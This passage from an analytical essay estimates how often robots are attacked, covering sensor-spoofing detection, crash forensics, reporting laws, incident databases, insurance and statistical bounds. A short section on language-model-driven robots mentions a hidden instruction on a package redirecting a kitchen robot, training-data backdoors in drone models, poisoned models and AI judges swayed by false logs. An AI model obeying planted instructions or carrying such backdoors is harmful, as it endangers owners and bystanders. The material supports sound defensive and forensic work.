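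- sensors *i* and *j* disagree when |yᵢ − yⱼ| > εᵢ + εⱼ
- the alarm goes off when they disagree more than eᵢ + eⱼ times within the shorter of their two windows.

When two sensors disagree, at least one must be outside its margin. If sensors i and j are outside their margins no more than the allowed eᵢ and eⱼ times, they can disagree at most eᵢ + eⱼ times. Any more disagreements trigger an alarm, which means at least one of the two has exceeded its allowance. To find out which one, the method assumes a maximum number of attacked sensors and flags any sensor that has triggered alarms with more than that number of others.

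Park and colleagues tried this on the LandShark, a wheeled robot that measures its speed with a satellite receiver and a wheel sensor on each side. They set the allowances by driving it over grass, asphalt and snow, where the wheels sometimes slip. For a window of 50 readings, or five seconds, they gave the receiver a margin of 0.19 metres per second and an allowance of 9 errors, and the left wheel sensor a margin of 0.195 and an allowance of 11. The alarm therefore goes off when the readings from these two sensors differ by more than 0.385 metres per second at least 21 times in five seconds.

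They then recorded 17 drives and added false values to the recordings. One simulated attack added a constant 0.8 metres per second to a sensor's readings, and another added a random amount up to that size. The third simulated a "greedy" attacker who knew the other sensors' readings and chose values that created as much uncertainty as possible without standing out.

| Window | False alarms | Constant error detected | Random error detected | Greedy attack detected |
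|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 readings | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| 50 readings | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 200 readings | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The test raised no false alarms in 17 drives, but that is still compatible with a false alarm in up to 16% of drives. The drive is the safest unit to count because the tests within a drive overlap. An attacker can also exploit the allowance for receiver errors. If he falsifies only 9 of every 50 satellite readings and the receiver makes no errors of its own, the readings still fit the model of a healthy receiver.

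A more basic limit is that the method classes brief faults as faults and lasting ones as attacks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they treat a permanently damaged sensor the same as an attacked one. That makes sense for steering the robot, which should ignore the sensor in either case, but it doesn't help with counting attacks, because a bent wheel sensor would enter the records as an attack.

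### Tracing and replaying a crash

Investigators have time for a more thorough analysis after a crash. Kim and colleagues built MAYDAY, a tool that looks for programming mistakes behind drone crashes. It adds detailed records of the program's execution to the ordinary flight log. After a crash, it finds the part of the control system that first behaved abnormally, then traces the data back through the program to the commands and code responsible.

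In one test, an operator raised a control setting because the drone had picked up a heavy package. The drone flew straight without trouble, but after a scheduled right-angle turn it became unstable and crashed. MAYDAY, a tool for investigating drone crashes, traced the crash to the change of setting, more than 9,000 control cycles before the drone went off course, and narrowed the search to 34 short blocks of code. The program had accepted a dangerous value without checking it. MAYDAY led to the code at fault in all 10 accidents that Kim and colleagues investigated.

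Choi and colleagues describe almost the same crash, except that an attacker raises the setting from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone makes deliveries for several days, then crashes when it has to turn sharply in a strong wind. The flawed code and the crash could be identical in both cases. Kim and colleagues accept that every accident in their tests could have had an accidental or a malicious cause, so finding the bug doesn't show whether anyone exploited it. They also leave out sensor spoofing, which doesn't originate in the program.

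RVPLAYER, built by Choi and colleagues, covers spoofing by replaying the flight in a simulator with one setting changed at a time. If the simulated drone crashes with the new setting and survives with the old one, the setting was a cause. The replay has to include the wind during the original flight, which most drones can't measure. RVPLAYER predicts how the drone should have moved given its motor commands and treats the difference from its real movement as the effect of wind and other disturbances. It records in detail only when the difference is large, which cut the data in the paper's example from 4.04 to 0.17 GB a day.

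To find a spoofed sensor, RVPLAYER first compares the drone's satellite navigation log with the place where the drone came down, which investigators can check. If the log puts the drone somewhere else at the time it came down, the satellite readings were wrong. If the two locations match, RVPLAYER uses the satellite readings to check the motion sensors, then uses the motion sensors to check the next sensor.

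Choi and colleagues staged 1,194 attacks, 1,146 of them by adding false positions to recordings from self-driving cars. They report that RVPLAYER found the causes without false positives. They also flew real drones while degrading the satellite signal, as tall buildings would. Five of these flights went more than a metre off course, and RVPLAYER correctly gave "GPS" as the cause each time. It also gave "GPS" when an attacker had spoofed the signal. An investigator therefore learns which sensor failed and roughly when, but still has to find out whether a person was responsible.

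The evidence that RVPLAYER produces no false positives comes from few cases. When Choi and colleagues compared it with two other methods, only 10 of the accidents had natural causes. RVPLAYER classified all 10 correctly, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. It also fails if the attacker has taken over the control software and can therefore falsify the log.

### Recorders for robots

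Kim and colleagues modeled their approach on aircraft accident investigation and would like drones to carry something like a flight recorder. Their version writes about 743 KB a second, nearly all of it data about the program, compared with about 15 KB for the ordinary log. A half-hour flight produces a manageable 1.3 GB, but at that rate a warehouse robot working around the clock would produce about 64 GB a day.

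RVPLAYER's selective recording suits such a robot better. Choi and colleagues also keep the raw sensor readings instead of the combined estimate the robot steers by, because combining them can filter out the false values an investigator needs. To help count attacks, a recorder should also log which account sent each command and which software version was running. Sending copies to a server would protect the evidence from a crash, but many owners wouldn't want more video leaving their homes. Flaws like those in the Shark and DJI vacuums might also let the intruder in through that server.

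Many diagnostic tools for self-driving vehicles need a scenario they can run repeatedly in a simulator, so investigators must recreate the incident before using them. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a system for heavy vehicles that ranks possible causes using only the incident recording. The system's evaluation draws on past bugs, which doesn't test whether it can recognise an attack.

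*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) analyses a drone crash to determine whether the cause was a backdoor planted through the training data of the drone's AI model. An ordinary flight log would not show this kind of attack, because the drone could have healthy sensors, an authorised pilot and no suspicious logins.

### When a language model gives the orders

When a robot runs on a language model, its actions have more possible causes, which investigators can't tell apart from motor and sensor logs alone. Suppose a kitchen robot throws away its owner's medicine. Someone may have hidden an instruction on a package, the model may have misread the label, or the owner may have said "clear the table" without thinking about the pills. The arm would make the same movements in all three cases. To identify the cause, an investigator needs the exact words and images that reached the model,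 but many owners would object to a robot that records all of them.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that investigators of AI incidents should always consider that a model may have done harm without being attacked. How sure they can be depends on their access to the system. In the paper's examples, a provider with the model and its training data traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. An investigator who has the logs but not the model reaches medium confidence, and one who can only query the system from outside reaches low confidence. A robot's owner or an accident investigator would often have only outside access.

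Replaying an incident is less conclusive for a robot that uses a language model than for a drone's control program. The model can answer the same request differently each time, so a harmless replay doesn't prove that someone had tampered with it. The provider may also have replaced the model since the incident.

Having another AI model review the logs introduces new errors. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) tested three models that judge from video whether a robot is making progress. All three changed their judgements when the accompanying text changed but the images stayed the same. A log can be false without an attack, for example when a controller reports success after the object has slipped out of the gripper. The paper recommends withholding the log when the question is about what the camera shows. In an attack investigation, it would be sensible to have the reviewer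 assess the video before reading the log.

### What a classifier's errors do to the count

Even a good classifier gives poor results when attacks are rare. Its sensitivity is the share of attacks it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-attacks it does not flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet records 10,000 anomalies, that 1% of them are attacks, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

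| | Anomalies | Flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are correct. If 0.1% of the anomalies were attacks, 9 of about 509 alarms, or 2%, would be correct. In the simulated oil wells, 16% of the data from faults was mislabelled as attacks. With similar error rates, at most about 5% of the alarms would be correct even if 1% of the anomalies were attacks.

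Wrong alarms would not matter for the count if an analyst could subtract them, and epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *q* is the share of anomalies flagged, the share that are really attacks is

(q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The fleet's *q* is 5.85%. With the correct specificity of 95%, the formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01, the true rate of 1%. But the analyst has to estimate the specificity, and a small error in that estimate changes the result greatly.

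| Assumed specificity | Estimated share of attacks |
|---|---|
| 94% | 0% (the formula gives slightly less than zero) |
| 95% | 1% |
| 96% | 2.2% |

If the 10,000 anomalies came from 1,000 robot-years of use, the attack rate would be between 0 and 0.22 per robot-year. The sensitivity matters much less, since raising it from 80% to 100% lowers the estimate only from 1.1% to 0.9%.

To measure the specificity, the analyst has to run the classifier on anomalies known not to be attacks. With 1,000 of them, the sampling error would be about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, so the share of attacks could be anywhere from 0% to 2.5%. Narrowing that range to between 0.5% and 1.5% would take about 10,000 anomalies. The tests of RVPLAYER included only 10 natural accidents, which is far too few.

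A bigger sample of confirmed non-attacks doesn't help if it differs from the anomalies in the field. When Aljumaily and colleagues applied their system unchanged to a new simulated site with a warmer climate and noisier instruments, it raised 0.55 false alarms a day, eleven times the intended number. It worked again after they refitted its physical model to normal data from the new site. A robot maker whose fleet moves from Arizona to Denver, or gets a new software version, would also have to measure the specificity again. And if an operator files unexplained anomalies as faults, the sample will include some attacks.

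Combining different kinds of evidence makes it more likely that a case identified as an attack is real. Suppose an investigator also checks login records, which confirm 80% of the flagged attacks but only 1% of the false alarms. That leaves 72 attacks and about 5 false alarms, so about 94% of the remaining cases are real. These figures are invented too, and they assume that the two checks fail independently. The main uncertainty in the count is then how many attacks the checks missed. An intruder who uses the owner's password looks legitimate in the login records every time, so 72 would be a minimum, and the logs wouldn't show how many more attacks there were.

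Investigating a few incidents thoroughly may be better than classifying all of them roughly. An operator could pick 300 of the 10,000 anomalies at random and have people examine the machines, call the account holders and replay the events. If they found 3 attacks, the estimate would be 1%, with a range of about 0.2% to 2.9%. That is hardly more precise than the classifier's estimate with 1,000 known non-attacks, but it doesn't require knowing the classifier's specificity. The investigators would still have to recognise an attack when they saw one, which took weeks at Maroochy while sewage spilled.

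## Why so few attacks are reported

An operator can recognise an attack and still leave almost no public record of it. Waymo authorised its investigators to report only seven of the roughly 30 Denver eggings to the police, and a count based on convictions would have included none. The public learned the total only because an investigator mentioned it to the police and journalists reported it.

An attack on a factory robot usually has to go through more steps before it is reported. Suppose staff recognise 100 successful attacks in a year. The shares below are invented.

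| Step | Share that passes | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tell the company's security team | 50% | 50 |
| The law requires a report | 40% | 20 |
| The company files the report | 80% | 16 |
| The authority publishes it | 50% | 8 |
| The published record identifies an attack | 50% | 4 |

Only 4% of the attacks become visible, although no single step removes more than 60% of those that reach it. If every company obeyed the law, the visible share would rise to 5%. Publishing every report instead would raise it to 8%, so stricter enforcement may achieve less than publication.

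Manufacturers may never learn of some attacks. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, the chief executive of Copla, says most companies watch their security mailbox but fewer think about what customers tell sales or support staff. He also worries about old software that a customer installed in 2021 and never updated. A manufacturer that doesn't know who still uses the software can't warn those customers about an attack or ask whether they have noticed one.

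Some attacks become public without going through any of these steps. The Ecovacs takeovers became widely known because owners described them to ABC News, but a factory worker who sees a robot arm misbehave may be unable to talk to a journalist because of a confidentiality agreement. Visibility, *d*, is therefore probably higher for conspicuous attacks in homes and streets than for similar attacks in factories, even if the factory has better engineers to investigate them.

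### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that admits a stranger controlled its robot may lose sales, and an injured person could use the admission in court. Contracts can also prevent a manufacturer from discussing what happened at a customer's site. Police looking for a suspect may ask a company not to release details. This should only delay publication, but the company has little reason to announce an old attack after the case closes.

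Reporting an attack to the police takes work, because somebody has to find the video and give a statement. If someone throws eggs at a robotaxi, the company may find it cheaper to clean the car than to report it. Staying quiet can also be sensible, because publicity may attract imitators, as the traffic-cone campaign in San Francisco did.

But companies sometimes gain from calling an incident an attack. A manufacturer accused of selling a dangerous robot may prefer to blame a hacker, or a customer who reused a password. Security companies can win business by publicising attacks. So the public record, which may leave out many real attacks, may also include a few incidents that were not attacks.

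### Claims of secret attacks

In February 2023, New York Institute of Technology's *Nizich on Cobots* (2023) drew attention to a Communications of the ACM article about attacks on collaborative robots, or cobots, which are designed to work close to people. In the article, Yair Attar, technology chief of the security company OTORIO, said there had been "several reported cyberattacks on cobots" and that details were often kept from the public.

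The statement may well be true, but it doesn't help count successful attacks. Attar named no victim, year or effect, so nobody can check whether the intruders moved a robot or only reached its network. According to the same article, cobots aren't necessarily the main targets, because malware can spread to them from other devices. If a second expert also mentioned "several" attacks, both might mean the same ones.

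Attar's company monitors industrial equipment, so he is more likely than most people to hear about attacks, but he also has a commercial interest in them. I take his remark as a reason not to treat the lack of named cases as proof that no attacks happened, but we can't estimate from it how many there were.

Companies could publish attack rates without naming the victims, so anonymity isn't the main problem. For example, a monitoring company could report that three of the 400 cobots it watched for a year carried out intruders' commands (invented figures), a rate of 0.0075 attacks per robot-year. An analyst would still want to know how the company's customers differed from others, since some may have bought monitoring because of an earlier attack.

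In the same article, Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro said he feared that intruders had left backdoors in robots for later use. This claim is even harder to use, because an undiscovered backdoor leaves no public evidence, so a lack of reported cases can't count against it. An analyst could include such a backdoor as a scenario but would need another source for its probability.

### What companies have to report

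Several laws require companies to report accidents or security incidents involving robots. None of them was designed to measure how often people attack robots.

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | Does the form ask about malice? | Are the reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Vehicle companies named in the order | Certain crashes that cause damage or injury | Not in the fields NHTSA lists | Yes, with redactions |
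| US workplace injuries | Employers | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses | No | Yes |
| US medical devices | Mainly manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Through a code for unauthorised access | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Yes | No, apart from some of the flaws |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. If an intruder remotely stopped a robotaxi on a motorway and every other driver avoided it, the order wouldn't require a report. It also wouldn't require one if someone trapped the car with a traffic cone without damaging it. If the hijacked robotaxi hit something, the company would have to report even minor damage, provided the driving system had been engaged in the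 30 seconds before the crash. The order's $1,000 threshold for property damage matters mainly when another vehicle hits the driverless car.

Even a filed crash report might not reveal an attack, because a redaction could remove the only sign of it. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the data include a written narrative and whether the police investigated. A company can ask to keep parts of the narrative confidential. When a man in Tempe jumped on a Waymo and broke its windshield, the narrative was the part of the filing that described the attack.

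The order is stricter about when companies must report. A customer's complaint or a news story counts as notice of a crash even before the company has verified it, so a company can't avoid reporting by not investigating. Late or false reports can lead to penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA's current files run from 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026, so they include some figures for 2026. They record crashes, so an analyst looking for attacks has to read the narratives. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes reported under the order. Reading that many narratives is manageable, since it would take about 50 hours at two minutes each. The count would be a minimum for attacks that caused crashes, and would miss most obstruction.

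Workplace injury records have a similar gap. US employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration about a death within eight hours, and about a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. The standard injury form has fields for what happened and which object harmed the worker, but none for whether someone had tampered with the object. An employer could therefore record a hand crushed by a hacked robot arm as an ordinary machine accident, and a hack that injured no one wouldn't appear in these records.

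Makers of surgical robots report adverse events to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports in a searchable database. A report can be coded as unauthorised access, but only if someone recognises the intrusion. The agency warns against calculating rates from these reports, since many events go unreported and nobody knows how often the devices were used.

### The first European reports

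The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers attacks more directly. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their connected products that attackers have exploited, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty covers robots sold before that date, and manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem. For a severe incident, they must state in the warning whether they suspect an unlawful or malicious act, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. For an exploited flaw, the form has a field for information about the attacker.

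These reports could miss cases like those described earlier. The researcher who found the Shark flaw took over only his own vacuums, so his work wouldn't trigger a report. DJI's letter suggested that a few people other than researchers had used the Romo flaw. If a manufacturer found reliable evidence of malicious use today, it would have to report it. But ENISA says manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September.

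The Ecovacs takeovers would be harder to classify. If the intruders used stolen passwords, they may not have exploited any flaw in the product. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether the takeovers were a severe incident, which roughly means one that harmed, or could have harmed, the product's ability to protect important data or functions. It could argue that the login system worked as designed, though the family an intruder shouted at through their vacuum might disagree.

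Even a complete set of reports wouldn't show how many robots were attacked, because a manufacturer has to submit only one notification for each exploited flaw or severe incident. Taking over every Shark vacuum that had replied to the researcher's probe might produce only one notification, the same number as taking over a single vacuum. The reports would be more useful for estimating how often attackers find a new way into a product than how many owners they affect.

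The number of reports also depends on how quickly manufacturers recognise attacks. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that the reporting period starts once an initial assessment makes it sufficiently certain that someone is exploiting a flaw. Manufacturers must assess every warning immediately, but a support ticket that arrives at the weekend and goes unnoticed doesn't start the reporting period. Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of global revenue give companies a reason to report attacks they recognise, but a manufacturer that mistakes attacks for faults will still file fewer reports than a more careful competitor, and may look safer as a result.

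Owners can't yet fill this gap, because the platform accepts reports only from manufacturers. ENISA plans to let anyone file voluntary reports later. Medical devices fall outside the Act because they have their own rules (Penningtons Manches Cooper, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

The reports go to national security teams and ENISA. Some of the flaws later appear in a public European database, but the reports don't. On 15 October 2026, five weeks after the duty began, ENISA's page did not show how many reports had been received. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028. Until then, the Act may help the authorities stop attacks without helping anyone else estimate a rate.

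The EU AI Act requires separate reports of "serious" incidents, but it defines these by the harm they cause, so taking over a robot without causing harm wouldn't count. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so there will probably be few reports about robots before then.

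### What gets into an incident database

Public databases of AI incidents don't depend on companies to report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes a database that then held more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 third-party reports. An attack has little chance of getting in unless somebody outside the company writes about it. Journalists tend to prefer events that are new, strange or on video, so they may cover the first egging of a robotaxi but probably not the tenth.

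The editors then have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues describe reports that combine many similar car accidents without enough detail to separate them. The 17 acts of vandalism against Waymo cars that San Francisco prosecutors blamed on one man could reasonably be one entry or 17. Either choice makes sense for a collection of failure reports, but an analyst who counts entries would get very different attack rates.

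Many attacks on robots may not belong in such a database, which defines an incident as a harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". When someone slashes a robotaxi's tyres, the AI system is closer to being the target than the cause. The OECD's incident monitor also relies on public reports, and its entry on the Ecovacs takeovers describes only one of the affected homes. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, includes case studies of researchers' exercises as well as real attacks, so counting its case studies doesn't give the number of real attacks either.

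A tracker from MIT uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries, and it labels about half of them intentional. Most entries in its category for malicious actors concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, in which people use AI against other people, for example by making a deepfake video to steal money. The intentional share therefore doesn't show what proportion of robot failures are attacks.

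The share of intentional incidents also depends on which incidents get reported. In a database of 50 intentional incidents and 50 accidents, the intentional share would rise from 50% to 67% if journalists stopped reporting half of the accidents, even if attacks were no more frequent. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

*CSETv0*, an older classification of about 100 incidents from the same AI Incident Database, gives a very different result. It classifies only 4 incidents as "deliberate or expected", 72 as accidents and 24 as unclear. The difference comes partly from the choice of incidents and partly from the definition of intent, which *CSETv0* bases on the point of view of the people responsible for the AI system. If a stranger made a delivery robot hit a pedestrian, the attack could count as an accident, because the robot's operator did not expect the collision.

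Sixteen of those incidents involved vehicles or mobile robots. Filtering for both that category and "deliberate or expected" would return at most four incidents, and could still miss every attack by an outsider. For a usable search, researchers have to read the descriptions and apply the same tests as for the remote takeovers: a deployed robot, an unauthorised person and a confirmed effect. They also have to state whether they are counting machines, attackers or news stories.

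VicOne counted "more than 20" incidents and disclosed flaws in a single tally covering 18 months. It presents this total as showing how quickly robots are becoming exposed to attack, but gives no total for an earlier period, so we can't tell whether the number is rising. More disclosures could also mean that more researchers are looking for flaws.

### Fleets that nobody counts

Even a complete list of attacks would give an attack rate only for robots whose exposure, such as miles driven, is known. Robotaxis are the easiest case, because Waymo publishes its mileage. NHTSA doesn't require companies to submit mileage or fleet size with their crash reports, and it warns against treating the reports as a representative sample. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call.

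For home robots, some of the best public counts come from people who found security flaws, as with the Shark and DJI vacuums and the Hookii lawnmowers. Each count covers one group of servers at one time, which isn't enough to show how many robots were in use over a whole year. The manufacturers presumably have better figures.

Sales figures don't show how many robots are in use either. In a hypothetical example, a company sells a million robot vacuums a year, and there are 30 attacks on them each year. If the vacuums last three years, about 3 million are working at any time, and the rate is 10 attacks per million robot-years. If they last six years, about 6 million are working, and the rate is 5. Some working vacuums will also be in storage, so the number in use is lower still.

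The right denominator for an attack rate depends on the attack. A vacuum that cleans for an hour a day may stay connected to the internet for all 24. An intruder could try to log in at any time, so connected hours are the better denominator for takeovers. Only the hour of cleaning matters for someone who wants to trip over the robot and blame it. In this example, the choice of denominator changes the rate by a factor of 24.

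### Why insurers don't have the numbers

Customers have a financial reason to tell insurers about losses, but a loss enters an insurer's records only if somebody has a policy that might cover it. Failure First claims in an unsigned brief that no insurer has yet explicitly covered physical damage from an attack on embodied AI. Product liability insurance covers harm from defective products, while cyber insurance typically excludes injuries and damage to property. If a hacked warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm, the claim may go to the employer's workers' compensation insurer, which could record it as an ordinary accident.

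Insurers struggle to start offering this cover because they need past claims to price it reliably, and they collect those claims only by offering it. Failure First suggests using attack success rates from experiments to charge less for robots that resist attacks better. The brief concedes that these rates don't measure how often incidents happen in use, and an insurer would still need to know how often people attempt attacks. Two warehouses with equally vulnerable robots could have very different losses if only one of them had an angry former employee.

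Reliable prices would also take a lot of claims. A traditional actuarial standard asks for enough claims that the observed number has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the expected number. If claims are independent, this requires

(1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that gives 90%. At an invented rate of one claim per 10,000 robot-years, an insurer would need about 10.8 million robot-years of experience. Accepting an error of 20% reduces this to 68 claims and about 680,000 robot-years.

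Attacks on robots often aren't independent, though. Robots that share an AI model or cloud service can fail together, even in different countries. A single attack across a fleet of 500 insured robots could produce far more than 68 claims in an afternoon. The insurer would then know what one attack costs, but very little about how often to expect another.

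## Putting an uncertain attack rate into a safety estimate

A company that puts robots among people has to judge the risk with whatever evidence it has, whereas an insurer can decline a risk it can't price. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company has run 1,000 robots for two years without a confirmed attack. It estimates that faults cause 0.0001 harms per robot-year and that 2% of successful attacks cause harm, and it wants an upper limit on the total rate of harm from faults and attacks.

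### What two quiet years establish

The fleet has 2,000 robot-years of exposure. As with the decoy robots, if attacks arrive independently at a constant rate of *r* per robot-year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−2,000*r*). The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

- e^(−2,000r) = 0.05
- r = −ln(0.05) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0015

Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% upper limit after *n* robot-years without an event is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit for Shark vacuums, one takeover per 87,000 robot-years, came from the same calculation.

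*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains what a 95% figure like this one means for self-driving cars. For this fleet, it means that if the true rate were above 0.0015, the chance of two years without an attack would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.0015. That probability would also depend on what the company believed beforehand.

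The limit of 0.0015 assumes that the company recognised every successful attack. Visibility, *d*, here means the share of successful attacks that the company's staff recognise, whether or not they become public, because the company is using its own records. If *d* is 0.1, the 2,000 robot-years count as only 200, and the limit rises to 3 ÷ 200 = 0.015.

| Visibility | Upper limit on attacks per robot-year | Harm from attacks at that limit | Harm from faults | Total |
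|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.00013 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

At the upper limit, attacks account for 23% of the harm if the company recognises all of them and 75% if it recognises a tenth. The two sources of harm are equal when *d*, the share of attacks it recognises, is 0.3. Whether the company should worry more about worn brakes or stolen passwords depends on *d*, which it has never measured. A first confirmed attack would matter less, raising the limit from 0.0015 to 0.0024 if the company recognises every attack.

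Harmful attacks are easier to recognise than harmless ones. If staff would recognise 90% of harmful attacks and have seen none, the rule of three gives an upper limit on their rate of 3 ÷ (2,000 × 0.9), or about 0.0017 per robot-year. This is more than five times the 0.0003 in the table, but it doesn't assume that 2% of attacks cause harm, so it is the limit to use if that figure is in doubt.

The fault rate also needs evidence beyond the operating record. Showing that faults cause no more than 0.0001 harms per robot-year would take 30,000 robot-years without such a harm, fifteen times what the fleet has. The gap is much larger for cars. Zhao and colleagues mention a fatality rate of 10^(−10) per mile as a likely target, and by the rule of three, demonstrating it would take 30 billion miles without a death. Companies therefore combine the operating record with component tests and design checks.

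### What the company believed beforehand

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each attack rate seemed before the fleet ran, and updates it with the fleet's record. Under a flat prior, all rates are equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, is proportional to 1/√*r*, so it gives more weight to rates near zero. With no events in 200 effective robot-years, the choice of prior changes the result considerably.

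| Prior | 95% limit on attacks per robot-year | Total harm at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.015 | 0.0004 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0096 | 0.00029 |
| Exponential, with a mean of 0.0004 | 0.0011 | 0.00012 |

An analyst might choose the exponential prior because a reference class, such as industrial controllers, suggests about 0.0004 attacks per robot-year. This prior has the same effect as observing 2,500 robot-years without an attack. The fleet adds another 200, so about 93% of the evidence behind the limit of 0.0011 comes from the controllers.

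Zhao and colleagues warn that when there are few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the prior, and that a complete prior distribution usually contains assumptions nobody can justify. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the company to state only that it is, say, 80% confident that the attack rate is below some target. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

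Let θ be the company's confidence that the rate is no higher than the target, ε, and let *p* be the limit it wants to claim. With no events in *n* robot-years, the least favourable prior puts all the confidence at exactly ε, the highest rate allowed there. It puts all the doubt just above *p*, where a record without attacks does least to dispel it. The company's confidence that the rate is below *p* is then at least

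θe^(−nε) ÷ [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)]

With 200 effective robot-years and a target of 0.001, the 95% limits are:

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is below 0.001 | 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.016 |
| 80% | 0.0088 |
| 90% | 0.0047 |

A company that starts out 80% confident gets a slightly lower limit than the Jeffreys prior gives, but it has to defend only one belief, which could still be wrong. For faults, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved safe. For attacks, the equivalent would be the share of robot models that passed similar security tests and then went years without a takeover, but hardly any such history exists.

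Using the worst prior doesn't make up for poor records either. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should intervene, for example by braking. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but the log may show only that it failed. They find that even conservative uses of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A robot's log that records an unexplained stop has a similar gap. The problem is probably worse for robots, because Salako and Muhammad assume that whoever sorts the failures gets them right, and earlier examples showed how badly a classifier can sort them when attacks are rare.

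### One attack on a thousand robots

All these limits rest on the assumption that each robot-year is a separate chance to see an attack, which is wrong for robots that share a server or an update channel. The fleet could face two kinds of threat. Intruders could take over robots separately, at a rate of 0.001 per robot-year, or somebody could take over all 1,000 at once, with a 0.001 chance each year.

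| | Separate attacks | Fleet-wide attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of compromised robots per year | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 |
| Chance of two years without an attack | e^(−2) ≈ 14% | 0.999² ≈ 99.8% |

Two years without an attack are some evidence against the separate attacks but almost none against the fleet-wide one. If the company initially thought the two threats equally likely, and knew that exactly one was real, this attack-free period would raise the probability of the fleet-wide threat from 50% to 88%.

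The company has two fleet-years of data on fleet-wide attacks, however many robots it owns, because the robots share a server. If *q* is the yearly probability of a fleet-wide attack, the chance of two years without one is (1 − *q*)², which falls to 5% only when *q* reaches 0.78. The 95% upper limit on *q* is therefore 0.78, and lowering it to 0.001 would take about 3,000 fleet-years without an attack.

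Adding robots to the same server doesn't lower the limit on fleet-wide attacks. If the company had run 10,000 robots, the limit on separate attacks would be a tenth as high, but the limit on fleet-wide attacks would still be 0.78, and a successful fleet-wide attack would reach ten times as many robots. In a real case, the Shark flaw exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuums for 141 days, but that is only 0.39 fleet-years. The limit calculated for those vacuums therefore applies to separate takeovers and is no evidence that fleet-wide attacks are rare.

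Companies could pool their records to get more fleet-years. Fifty comparable fleets, each watched for ten years without a fleet-wide attack, would bring the limit down to 0.006 per year. But fleets that rent the same cloud service or use the same software library aren't independent, and a flaw in the library could expose several of them in one week.

An attack on a whole fleet may be easier to notice than an attack on one robot. If each of 1,000 owners had an independent 10% chance of noticing a takeover, at least one almost certainly would. But the chances may not be independent. If an intruder only watches through the cameras and never moves the robots, every owner might miss the attack for the same reason, and 1,000 owners may be no more likely to notice it than one.

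Many attacks would fall between the two extremes, because an intruder who takes over one robot tries the same method on a few more. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to software tests whose results may depend on one another, using a separate probability that the software fails again right after a failure. If that probability is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. A record without failures then limits only how often a run begins, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate is ten times higher. A company that hasn't yet seen an attack also has no data to estimate how long a run would be.

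The two threats have the same average, but they aren't equally bad. If each attacked robot has a 2% chance of hurting someone, a fleet-wide attack would hurt about 20 people, possibly within minutes, while separate attacks at the same average rate would hurt an average of one person every 50 years.

### When the attack rate changes

The rule of three also assumes a constant rate. If the rate of separate attacks doubles every year, the expected number over the two years is 1,000 × (*r* + 2*r*), where *r* is the rate in the first year. Setting this equal to 3 gives a limit of 0.001 for the first year and 0.004 for the third. The usual calculation would give 0.0015 for every year, but the company is about to start the third year, when the limit is almost three times as high.

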